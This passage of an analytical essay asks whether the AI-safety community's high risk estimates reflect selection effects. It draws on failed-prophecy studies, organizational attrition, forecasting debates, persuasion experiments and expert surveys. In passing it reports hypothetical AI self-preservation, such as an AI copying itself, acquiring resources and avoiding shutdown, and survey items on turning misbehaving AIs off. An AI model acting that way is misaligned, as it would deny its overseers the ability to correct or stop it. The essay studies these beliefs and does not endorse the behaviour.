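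Aaron Gulyas, a historian who studies UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and her closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, became more committed to UFOs after the predicted flood failed to arrive. Kelly accepts that the three went on to study messages from space together in Latin America. He doesn't count this as surviving belief, because the flood's failure to arrive didn't test belief in UFOs in general. The detail matters a little more for evaporative cooling, since the people who stuck together were the most committed. But there were only three of them, and they held similar beliefs before they met.

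Studies of other failed prophecies also count against the idea. Kelly cites a 1983 study by Balch and colleagues of a Baha'i sect that predicted an apocalypse. After the prediction failed, the sect shrank, and its members' conviction and enthusiasm fell. If the doubters had left and nobody else had changed, average conviction should have risen. Yudkowsky's essay also mentions the Jehovah's Witnesses, who expected Armageddon in 1975. The organization survived, but a study of Dutch Witnesses found that the failure hurt their recruiting.

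In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), a survey of the wider literature, Kelly argues that groups most often disband after a failed prophecy. Scholars had concluded otherwise partly because surviving cults are much easier to find and study than disbanded ones. Yudkowsky's impression that cults often come back stronger may therefore also be partly due to a selection effect.

### Exit and complaint

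In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organization that is getting worse can quit, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. He assumed that complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money, while leaving usually takes none of these. So where exit is easy, many people leave without complaining.

The people who leave first are often those whose complaints would have done the most good. Hirschman described them as a firm's most quality-conscious customers or an organization's most valuable members, and wrote that their exit "fatally weakened" voice. Loyalty helps by keeping them around long enough to argue.

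The people Hirschman describes as leaving need not be skeptics. Those who care most about the AI safety community's work might quit because they think it does too little to prevent extinction. If the two members of the group of ten whose estimates are 80 and 90 percent left for that reason, the group would lose two of its harshest critics, and its average estimate would fall from 45.5 to about 36 percent.

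Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice, because the effort of speaking up can itself be rewarding. Some people like to argue, or feel better for having taken part. A community could keep such critics even when leaving is easy, though their objections may differ from those of the people who left quietly.

Economists have tested Hirschman's ideas mainly on customers. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a model in which people complain more when a few firms dominate a market, and tested it with tweets to major American airlines. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, showed that in theory competition could make complaints either more or less common, but their data on complaints about local telephone service gave Hirschman's conjecture considerable support. A researcher whose field has one large funder is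 only a little like a passenger stuck with one airline, because the researcher also needs the funder to renew grants.

Being able to leave can also make people's complaints more effective. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders can change policy to stop members from leaving, and members with a say in policy get a share of what everyone gains when members stay. A laboratory has more reason to listen to the doubts of a respected researcher it badly wants to keep than to those of a newcomer it could replace from the next round of applicants.

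### Who quits a firm

Benjamin Schneider, an organizational psychologist, proposed in 1987 that organizations grow more uniform through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who seem to fit, and employees leave if they turn out not to fit. The model doesn't require any individual to change. It covers values and attitudes as well as personality, but most tests of it have measured personality.

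Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations and found that the organization a manager worked for accounted for 24 percent of the variation in scores on the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, or 16 percent after allowing for industry. Most of the variation was therefore among managers within the same organization.

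*Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* (2021) repeated the exercise with 2,745 managers in 165 European organizations and also measured how closely managers at the same organization agreed in their personality profiles. Agreement was only 10 to 39 percent within organizations, compared with 30 to 63 percent within industries and 56 to 68 percent within countries. Few people choose their country the way they choose an employer, so Schneider's cycle can't explain much of the agreement within countries. Other studies have found more support for his theory. *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations*, which also measured agreement directly, found that members of most groups were alike on most traits. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, found similarity within both organizations and occupations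 among 6,582 people.

A firm's staff may be alike because similar people joined or because those who differed quit, and a snapshot of the staff can't show which. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* (Bretz and Dreher, 1990) isolated the effect of quitting by using the records of 529 managers, professionals and technical staff whom a multinational oil company hired between 1964 and 1966. The company tested them on ten personality traits soon after hiring them. Over 15 years 355 of them left, mostly by choice, and 174 stayed. The stayers did not differ significantly from the leavers on any trait, and their scores were no more tightly bunched.

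This is a fairly demanding test because two thirds of the employees left. That makes f / (1 − f) about 2, so the stayers' average would differ from the original average by about twice as much as the leavers' average did. The researchers calculated that they had a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect that explained just 1 percent of the variation. They suggested that attitudes, values and interests would be better to study.

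The evidence for selective exit is stronger for political views, which are also closer to what matters for the AI safety community. *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* (Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura) matched top executives of about 1,500 large American firms to voter registration records from 2008 to 2022. Executives whose party differed from their team's majority were more likely to leave, and new arrivals increasingly shared the majority's party. The pool of executives was becoming more Democratic, which should have made teams more mixed, but this sorting cancelled about three quarters of that change.

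In private equity, however, Sekou Bermiss and Rory McDonald found that conservative political misfits left much faster than liberal ones, and that being a misfit made liberals less likely to leave, according to the McCombs School of Business article *Political Misfits in the Workplace*. They judged firms' leanings from political donations.

So people who disagree with their colleagues sometimes leave sooner, and sometimes stay and hold to their views. All of these employees also had salaries at stake and could do their jobs without agreeing about politics. A researcher who stops believing in AI existential risk has lost the main reason for doing the work, so disagreement is probably a stronger motive to leave than it is at an oil company. Online communities would make a closer comparison. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* cites 2014 work by Butler and colleagues that extended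 Schneider's model to such communities, but that work was mainly about how large and resilient they become rather than their members' opinions.

### When departures leave the average alone

If people leave for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, the average shouldn't move in any particular direction. When two of the ten members leave at random, the expected average is still 45.5 percent, and the chance that the two lowest leave is 1 in 45. But in a group this small, the average of the eight who remain varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so a shift of a few points after two departures is weak evidence that doubters are leaving.

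An involuntary departure can still depend on what the person believes. Fos and colleagues found that when chief executives left firms whose politics they didn't share, the firm was more likely to have pushed them out. In the AI safety community, the end of a grant is a neutral reason for leaving only if funders are equally willing to renew the grants of people who doubt the risk.

Departures at both extremes can also leave the average almost unchanged. If everyone at least 30 points from the average left the group of ten, the members at 5, 10, 80 and 90 percent would go, and the other six would average 45. Their views would be closer together, but they would be no more worried on average. Anyone who looked only at the average would miss that the group had lost its strongest critics on both sides.

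New members can restore the balance only if they are unusually skeptical. If two people join after the two members with the lowest estimates have left, and the newcomers are typical of the original ten, the average falls only from 55 to 53.1 percent. To bring it back to 45.5 percent, the newcomers would have to average 7.5 percent. People with such low estimates are the least likely to apply.

Finally, some people leave a job or a group but keep arguing with its members. If the two who left the group of ten still comment on its forum, the member at 20 percent still has allies there, and the others still hear the case for lower numbers. The average among members is 55 percent either way, but Yudkowsky's second stage is less likely to follow.

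## Experiments that make skeptics hear the arguments out

If Trammell is right, most people who lose interest in the case for AI existential risk would stay unpersuaded even if they heard all of it. Researchers can test this by having such people hear the full case and asking them before and after how likely they think an existential catastrophe is. In the most thorough attempt, researchers paid 11 skeptics to study and debate the case for eight weeks. The skeptics finished almost exactly as skeptical as they began, but that result has more than one explanation.

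### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute first brought the two sides together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent track records on short-term questions. They had incentives to predict well and to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and neither group persuaded the other much.

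Critics blamed the format, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, collects their complaints. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough. One participant, Damien Laird, saw his team's discussions dwindle. Another, Peter McCluskey, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

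McCluskey also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI advances were hype. He was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them. An entry filter would produce insiders like him, who seldom meet a common objection and have no reply ready when they do.

### Eight weeks of debate

The institute designed a follow-up with these complaints in mind and ran it in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. A version of the results appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

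The 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1 percent and stood out for careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned side, the institute looked for 11 people it expected to put the chance above 10 percent. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because the field's largest funder helped choose the advocates, the case for worry should have been argued well.

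Participants could claim pay for up to ten hours a week. The skeptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's cofounder Holden Karnofsky, and other material that the organization's staff suggested. Most also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. Between calls they argued on the project's forum, where moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

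The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved slightly closer together, but the skeptics' mean fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth apparent increase only corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

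The skeptics' arguments explain little of that decline. Three of the six cited the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. One of the others had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, another had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to leave survivors, and the last gave no reason. The institute had no comparison group of similar people who didn't take part in the debate, so it can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news during those eight weeks.

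The definition of catastrophe also matters, because it left out futures in which billions of people survive but AI systems permanently hold the power. It covered only extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing on it might be misleading.

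### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, the institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave mostly the same lists. Concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be hard and distrusted theory without real examples. The skeptics knew that the other side considered alignment an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make companies careless.

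Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a lack of engagement or understanding isn't the main reason the skeptics and the concerned group disagree. They call their evidence for this "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. Moderate seems right, because the skeptics' account of the case for worry leaves out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. A reader noticed the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

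The omission matters because long chains of events were central to the dispute. Many skeptics reasoned that extinction requires a series of things to go wrong, which seldom happens. Three of them named this as their main disagreement with the other side. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning. Teshi's own reasoning was "default-failure", in which a series of things has to go right for humanity to survive.

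Suppose there are four independent conditions, each with a 50 percent chance of being met. If AI destroys humanity only when all four are met, the risk is about 6 percent. If humanity survives only when all four are met, the risk is about 94 percent. Two people could be equally unsure about every condition and end up this far apart because they disagree about what happens by default.

The skeptics also doubted that arguments with many steps help much in predicting the future. One, with the alias Blake, was "deeply suspicious" of scenarios that looked reasonable on paper and doubted they would have much to do with reality. Concerned participants replied that past rates of change are a poor guide to something as new as AI smarter than people.

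If distrust of long arguments is a lasting trait, a community that recruits through long arguments will attract people who lack it. Its members would resemble the easily convinced half of the population in the earlier example. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know whether the two groups would differ in the same way on other subjects. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that trusting such arguments only about AI might be special pleading. Another suggested that the pattern comes from the structure of the debate, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the historical record.

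### What they agreed on, and whom they trusted

The two groups were closer on some questions than in their headline numbers. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or lead to very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 percent chance.

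The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics disliked their label, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." So the study mostly concerns people who consider the danger real but much smaller or further away, and it provides less evidence about those who think it imaginary.

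Neither side trusted the other's judgment much. The institute asked participants how they would react if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates of the risk. The concerned group ranked this among the most informative events it could imagine. Of the nine skeptics who answered, seven said it wouldn't change their forecast at all. They would learn more if superforecasters became worried.

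This limits what an insider critic can achieve. A prominent alignment researcher who became less worried would influence colleagues, but most of these skeptics would carry on as before, because they already discount that researcher's current opinion.

### Why the skeptics stayed skeptical

The result fits the entry-filter account, since eleven people who had rejected the case heard much more of it and none ended with a forecast above 2 percent. It also fits the view that skeptics are stubborn, since someone who has recorded a forecast below 1 percent and defended it in writing may not give it up whatever they hear. Both explanations predict nearly the same outcome, so the result gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

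The choice of participants adds to the difficulty. Trammell's prediction is about people picked at random, but the institute picked these people because they disagreed. The skeptics had already gone through a tournament without becoming worried, so anyone whom a few months of argument would convince was no longer among them. They had also volunteered for weeks of further debate, which people who normally lose interest in the subject would be unlikely to do. There were only 11 skeptics, so even if one in five such skeptics would come around after 80 hours, the group would contain no converts about 9 percent of the time.

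Some evidence suggests that the skeptics were not simply stubborn. Nine of the 11 changed their forecasts, though only slightly. They also said that a demonstration would affect them. The median skeptic expected to go from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but within weeks a few had lowered them because of politicians' new interest in AI.

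Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers 29 scholars who took part in 13 of them. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent described some change, 24 percent described none and 41 percent said it was complicated. The sample includes only people who completed a project, and the most stubborn may have quit before the end. Some of these scholars could also learn from the results of joint studies, while the AI debaters had little except one another's arguments.

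One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary wrote that if an argument can't persuade a group of smart people with good records in prediction, that is an "extremely strong signal" that it isn't good enough. He added that superforecasters would have lost little by admitting that the risk was 2 or 3 percent.

The strength of the signal depends on how such people respond to good arguments. Suppose each skeptic had a 30 percent chance of being persuaded if the case were sound and a 10 percent chance if it weren't. If one skeptic stays unconvinced, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, which is weak evidence against the case. If 11 stayed unconvinced independently, the ratio would be about 0.06, which is strong evidence. But these 11 shared a reading list and a forum, and the institute had chosen them because they were unconvinced, so the true ratio is probably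 much closer to 0.78.

### How the forecasts turned out

The commenter's argument also relies on the superforecasters' record, most of which comes from questions that resolve within two years. The tournament provides a newer record, partly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

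Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
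| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts had given the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The experts' advantage is real but much smaller than the factor of about 65 that comes from multiplying these ratios, because the questions aren't independent. All four measure the same rapid progress in language models.

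Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than those who did worse. So picking the better forecasters doesn't settle the argument, at least until more questions resolve in 2030. The scores also come from the tournament, not the 2023 debate, for which the institute recruited the concerned side separately.

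The AI results weaken one of the skeptics' reasons, that 2100 is too early for an AI capable of causing extinction, but they don't affect the skeptics' doubts about whether such an AI would want to harm people. Forecasters may also be learning. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a later survey was fairly close on most tests. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40 percent and the best result was 40.7. Their one large miss was again an underestimate, by 20 points on the hacking test Cybench.

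### One essay, one argument

Eighty hours is a lot to ask of a skeptic, and other experimenters have used more people and much less argument. In the first large attempt, in 2016, Alexander asked about three thousand readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays made the case for worrying about AI, and the fifth, on whether the world is a simulation, was a placebo.

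Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that readers' concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays did about equally well, and all beat the placebo. After a month, about two thirds of the effect remained. The effect was small, but unlike the institute's debate, the experiment had a comparison group and a follow-up.

The experiment's weakness was its audience. Only about 2 percent of the readers had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and many were fond of Alexander, so they may have been too polite to tell him that his essays hadn't persuaded them. A commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second. If those who found the topic tiresome were less likely to return, the lasting effect is smaller than it looks.

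The comments also show people dropping out for reasons that Trammell's model leaves out. One reader got bored and gave up in the second paragraph. Another stopped when the author told her that she probably expected a smart machine to see that making paperclips is pointless. She expected no such thing and felt patronized, though she and the author agreed on the point.

Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument. Before reading, people rated the likelihood of human-level AI before 2100 at 5.7 out of 10, lower than the likelihood that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (6.4) or would defeat humanity if it did (6.8). By 2023, even the institute's skeptics gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90 percent chance. The questions differ, but opinion on that step has clearly moved, so someone who dropped the subject in 2016 because human-level AI seemed centuries away would need a different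 reason today.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four quick polls of the American public, with about 570 respondents in all. Each person gave a p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, rated it and gave a p(doom) again. In the first round, where counterarguments were listed under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 80 tries.

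The main round, with 500 people, left out the counterarguments. This time 20 percent of respondents (about 100 people) raised their estimates and 15 percent (about 75) lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between these two groups about 7 percent of the time. The pollsters attributed the reversal to removing the counterarguments. This is plausible, but they compared different rounds instead of randomly splitting one group in two.

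The polls also give reasons to doubt how much such numbers mean. The pollsters included a dummy among the eleven arguments. They introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only a claim that AI might contribute a lot to music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. People who answered with a slider also changed their numbers more often than people who typed them or pressed a button. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking.

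Even so, the reversal suggests that a person's opinion may depend on whether they stop after an argument, the objection to it or the reply to the objection. Insiders have usually heard the replies, while many people who left early haven't. A commenter proposed adding a response to each counterargument, and guessed that this might reverse the result again or only cancel the effect of showing an objection. Either way, whoever chooses what participants read last has some influence over the result.

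### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had the last 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares were studying the effect of their own event, at which one spoke and the other moderated. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded.

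The median answer before the talk was about 50 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. Unlike the audience, the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development, and AI advanced a good deal between the survey and the talk. But much of the tenfold gap probably reflects who chooses to attend an evening talk with that title.

After the event, the median was about 70 percent. This makes the shift look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 went up, 6 went down and 54 stayed where they were. The changes depended on how much people said they had heard about the subject before:

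| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Most of the newcomers became more worried, which is some evidence of a persuasion effect, though it comes from only nine people who had chosen to attend. The experts' results are harder to interpret. Only two of the ten changed how worried they were. Even if experts were as likely to become more worried as people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8 percent chance that nobody in a group of ten did.

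Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who hardly knew them. If hearing the case raised people's estimates permanently, the well-informed should have started higher. Perhaps the effect of a talk wears off, or perhaps people who know little about AI risk attend such a talk only if they are already alarmed, which would make their starting estimates as high as those of the well-informed. Among Alexander's readers in 2016, by contrast, those who knew more about the subject tended to think it more important. He suspected that they had studied it because they thought it mattered.

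Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience was self-selected and that people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him. The study also has a small attrition problem, since 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first survey could not be matched to a second. If people annoyed by the talk were less likely to answer again, the average rise is too high. There was also no follow-up survey a month later.

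### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody has randomly assigned people to hear the whole case and then checked on them a year later. Alexander assigned essays at random and followed up with readers, but each person read only one essay. The Forecasting Research Institute kept skeptics engaged for weeks but chose them for their opinions. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also assigned reading at random, but only a brief passage.

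Such an experiment could start with people drawn at random from a population such as recent computer science graduates, whatever they think about AI. The researchers would pay one group to work through all of the arguments, objections and replies. Skeptics would choose half of the material, and each side would get the last word equally often. A second group would receive the same material but could stop at any time. A third would spend its paid hours on an unrelated subject, to measure how much the news alone changes opinions. The researchers would ask about each step of the arguments separately and include people who quit in the results, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection.

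Comparing the first two groups would measure the filter directly. In the earlier five-step example, 80 percent of the people who choose to stay until the last step believe the whole argument, compared with 33 percent of everyone who starts. If about 33 percent of the paid listeners ended up believing it, most of the agreement among volunteers who finished would be a selection effect. If about 80 percent did, most of the people who normally leave would have changed their minds by staying. With 100 paid listeners, the margin of error would be about nine points, small enough to tell these results apart. Paying 100 listeners and 100 people in the comparison group $50 an hour for 80 hours each would cost $800,000, less than 0.25 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

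There is some reason to expect that such experiments would change skeptics' minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on earlier work in which a conversation with an AI, tailored to each person's reasons, durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs almost immune to evidence. A similar tool could answer each participant's particular objection to the case for AI risk, which a fixed reading list can't do. But the researchers in those studies knew that they were arguing against unfounded theories. Nobody can be that sure about AI risk, so some participants would need an equally well-tailored case against it. A high rate of conversion would show that the arguments are persuasive, but not whether they are correct.

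The participants who remained unconvinced would also be useful, because after 80 paid hours they would know the standard replies and could explain which ones had not convinced them and why.

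## Surveys of who is inside, who leaves and why

In surveys, people inside the AI safety community are far more worried about AI than other AI researchers are. A few organizations have also tried to count the members who leave, and they found that few of the most involved people do so in any one year. But most of these figures describe effective altruism as a whole, and hardly anyone has asked the people who left whether they changed their minds about AI.

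### Safety researchers and other experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about one in ten replied. The 111 respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. These are the average scores for six of the statements:

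| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
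| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differ most from everyone else on whether the risks are overstated and whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. They differ much less on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves. So more of the disagreement is about step four in the compressed version of Carlsmith's argument, where unwanted power-seeking grows until nobody can stop it, than about step three, where it begins.

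Very few safety researchers took part. Field gives their share as 9.3 percent, which fits 8 people out of 86 but no whole number out of 111. Their average scores are all sevenths (1.57 is 11/7), so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field himself was a fellow. With seven people, chance could easily shift an average by half a point but is very unlikely to produce a gap of 1.7 points. Still, the exact size of the gap may reflect this one fellowship more than the field.

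Field found that people who thought future AIs would be mere tools also tended to think that someone could switch them off and that the risks were overstated. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People who expected AIs to have drives toward self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should be concerned, which he calls the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. These correlations don't divide the respondents into two camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least one person in five agreed with both.

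### Does unfamiliarity cause skepticism?

Field also asked how well people knew AI safety terms. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15 percent thought we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

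Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, many people turn away from AI safety before they hear the best arguments for it, and better teaching might persuade some of them.

But worry could also come first, because people who are already concerned have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Kestin and Soares found that the people who came to Soares's talk at Harvard were already worried when they arrived. Similarly, most philosophers of religion are theists while most other philosophers are not, probably in part because believers are more likely to choose the subject.

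The correlation of −0.23 is also weak. Familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, and the seven safety researchers may be responsible for much of that. If they were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term than everyone else, and familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents, the whole sample would still show a correlation of between −0.13 and −0.16, depending on how many people answered the question. So more than half of the correlation could exist simply because people who work on AI safety know its terms and worry about AI.

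Field tried to directly test the effect of reading by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the WIRED article did.

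Field thinks the result may reflect settled worldviews. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so he could easily have missed a half-point shift. A short passage is also a poor test of his own explanation, because five minutes of reading can't give anyone the familiarity that comes from years in a field.

### Skeptics who don't answer

A survey can lose skeptics the same way a reading group does. In October 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. Although 68 percent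 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more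 work.

Dietterich's refusal shows how the entry filter affects a questionnaire. He rejected a premise, so his opinion isn't in the results. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post announcing the findings, suspected that many other opinions were missing too, since researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that such losses were small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. An informal poll suggested that perhaps 10 percent of nonrespondents stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace doubts the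 share was that high.

Her conclusion holds even if the poll was right. About 85 percent of those invited did not respond, so the objectors would be 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If all of them had answered "zero" and the other non-respondents resembled the people who took part, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. According to AI Impacts, that is still 5 percent on at least one of the two types of question about extinction.

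It would matter more if worried people were generally more likely to respond. If 40 percent of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, and such people were three times as likely as others to take part, their share among all the researchers would be only 18 percent. Nobody has shown that the tendency is this strong, and Grace has a good argument that it isn't. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

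That argument is a good response to the worry that enthusiasts inflated the result, but it doesn't make up for the absence of people like Dietterich, who considered the question and rejected its terms. Respondents who have barely considered the question can't represent them, so a survey can have a sound median and still miss the best-informed objections.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace still listed the results as "coming soon" in late 2025, and they had not appeared by March 2026, so the published figures date from when AI systems were much weaker.

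In a rival survey in mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 percent named an existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

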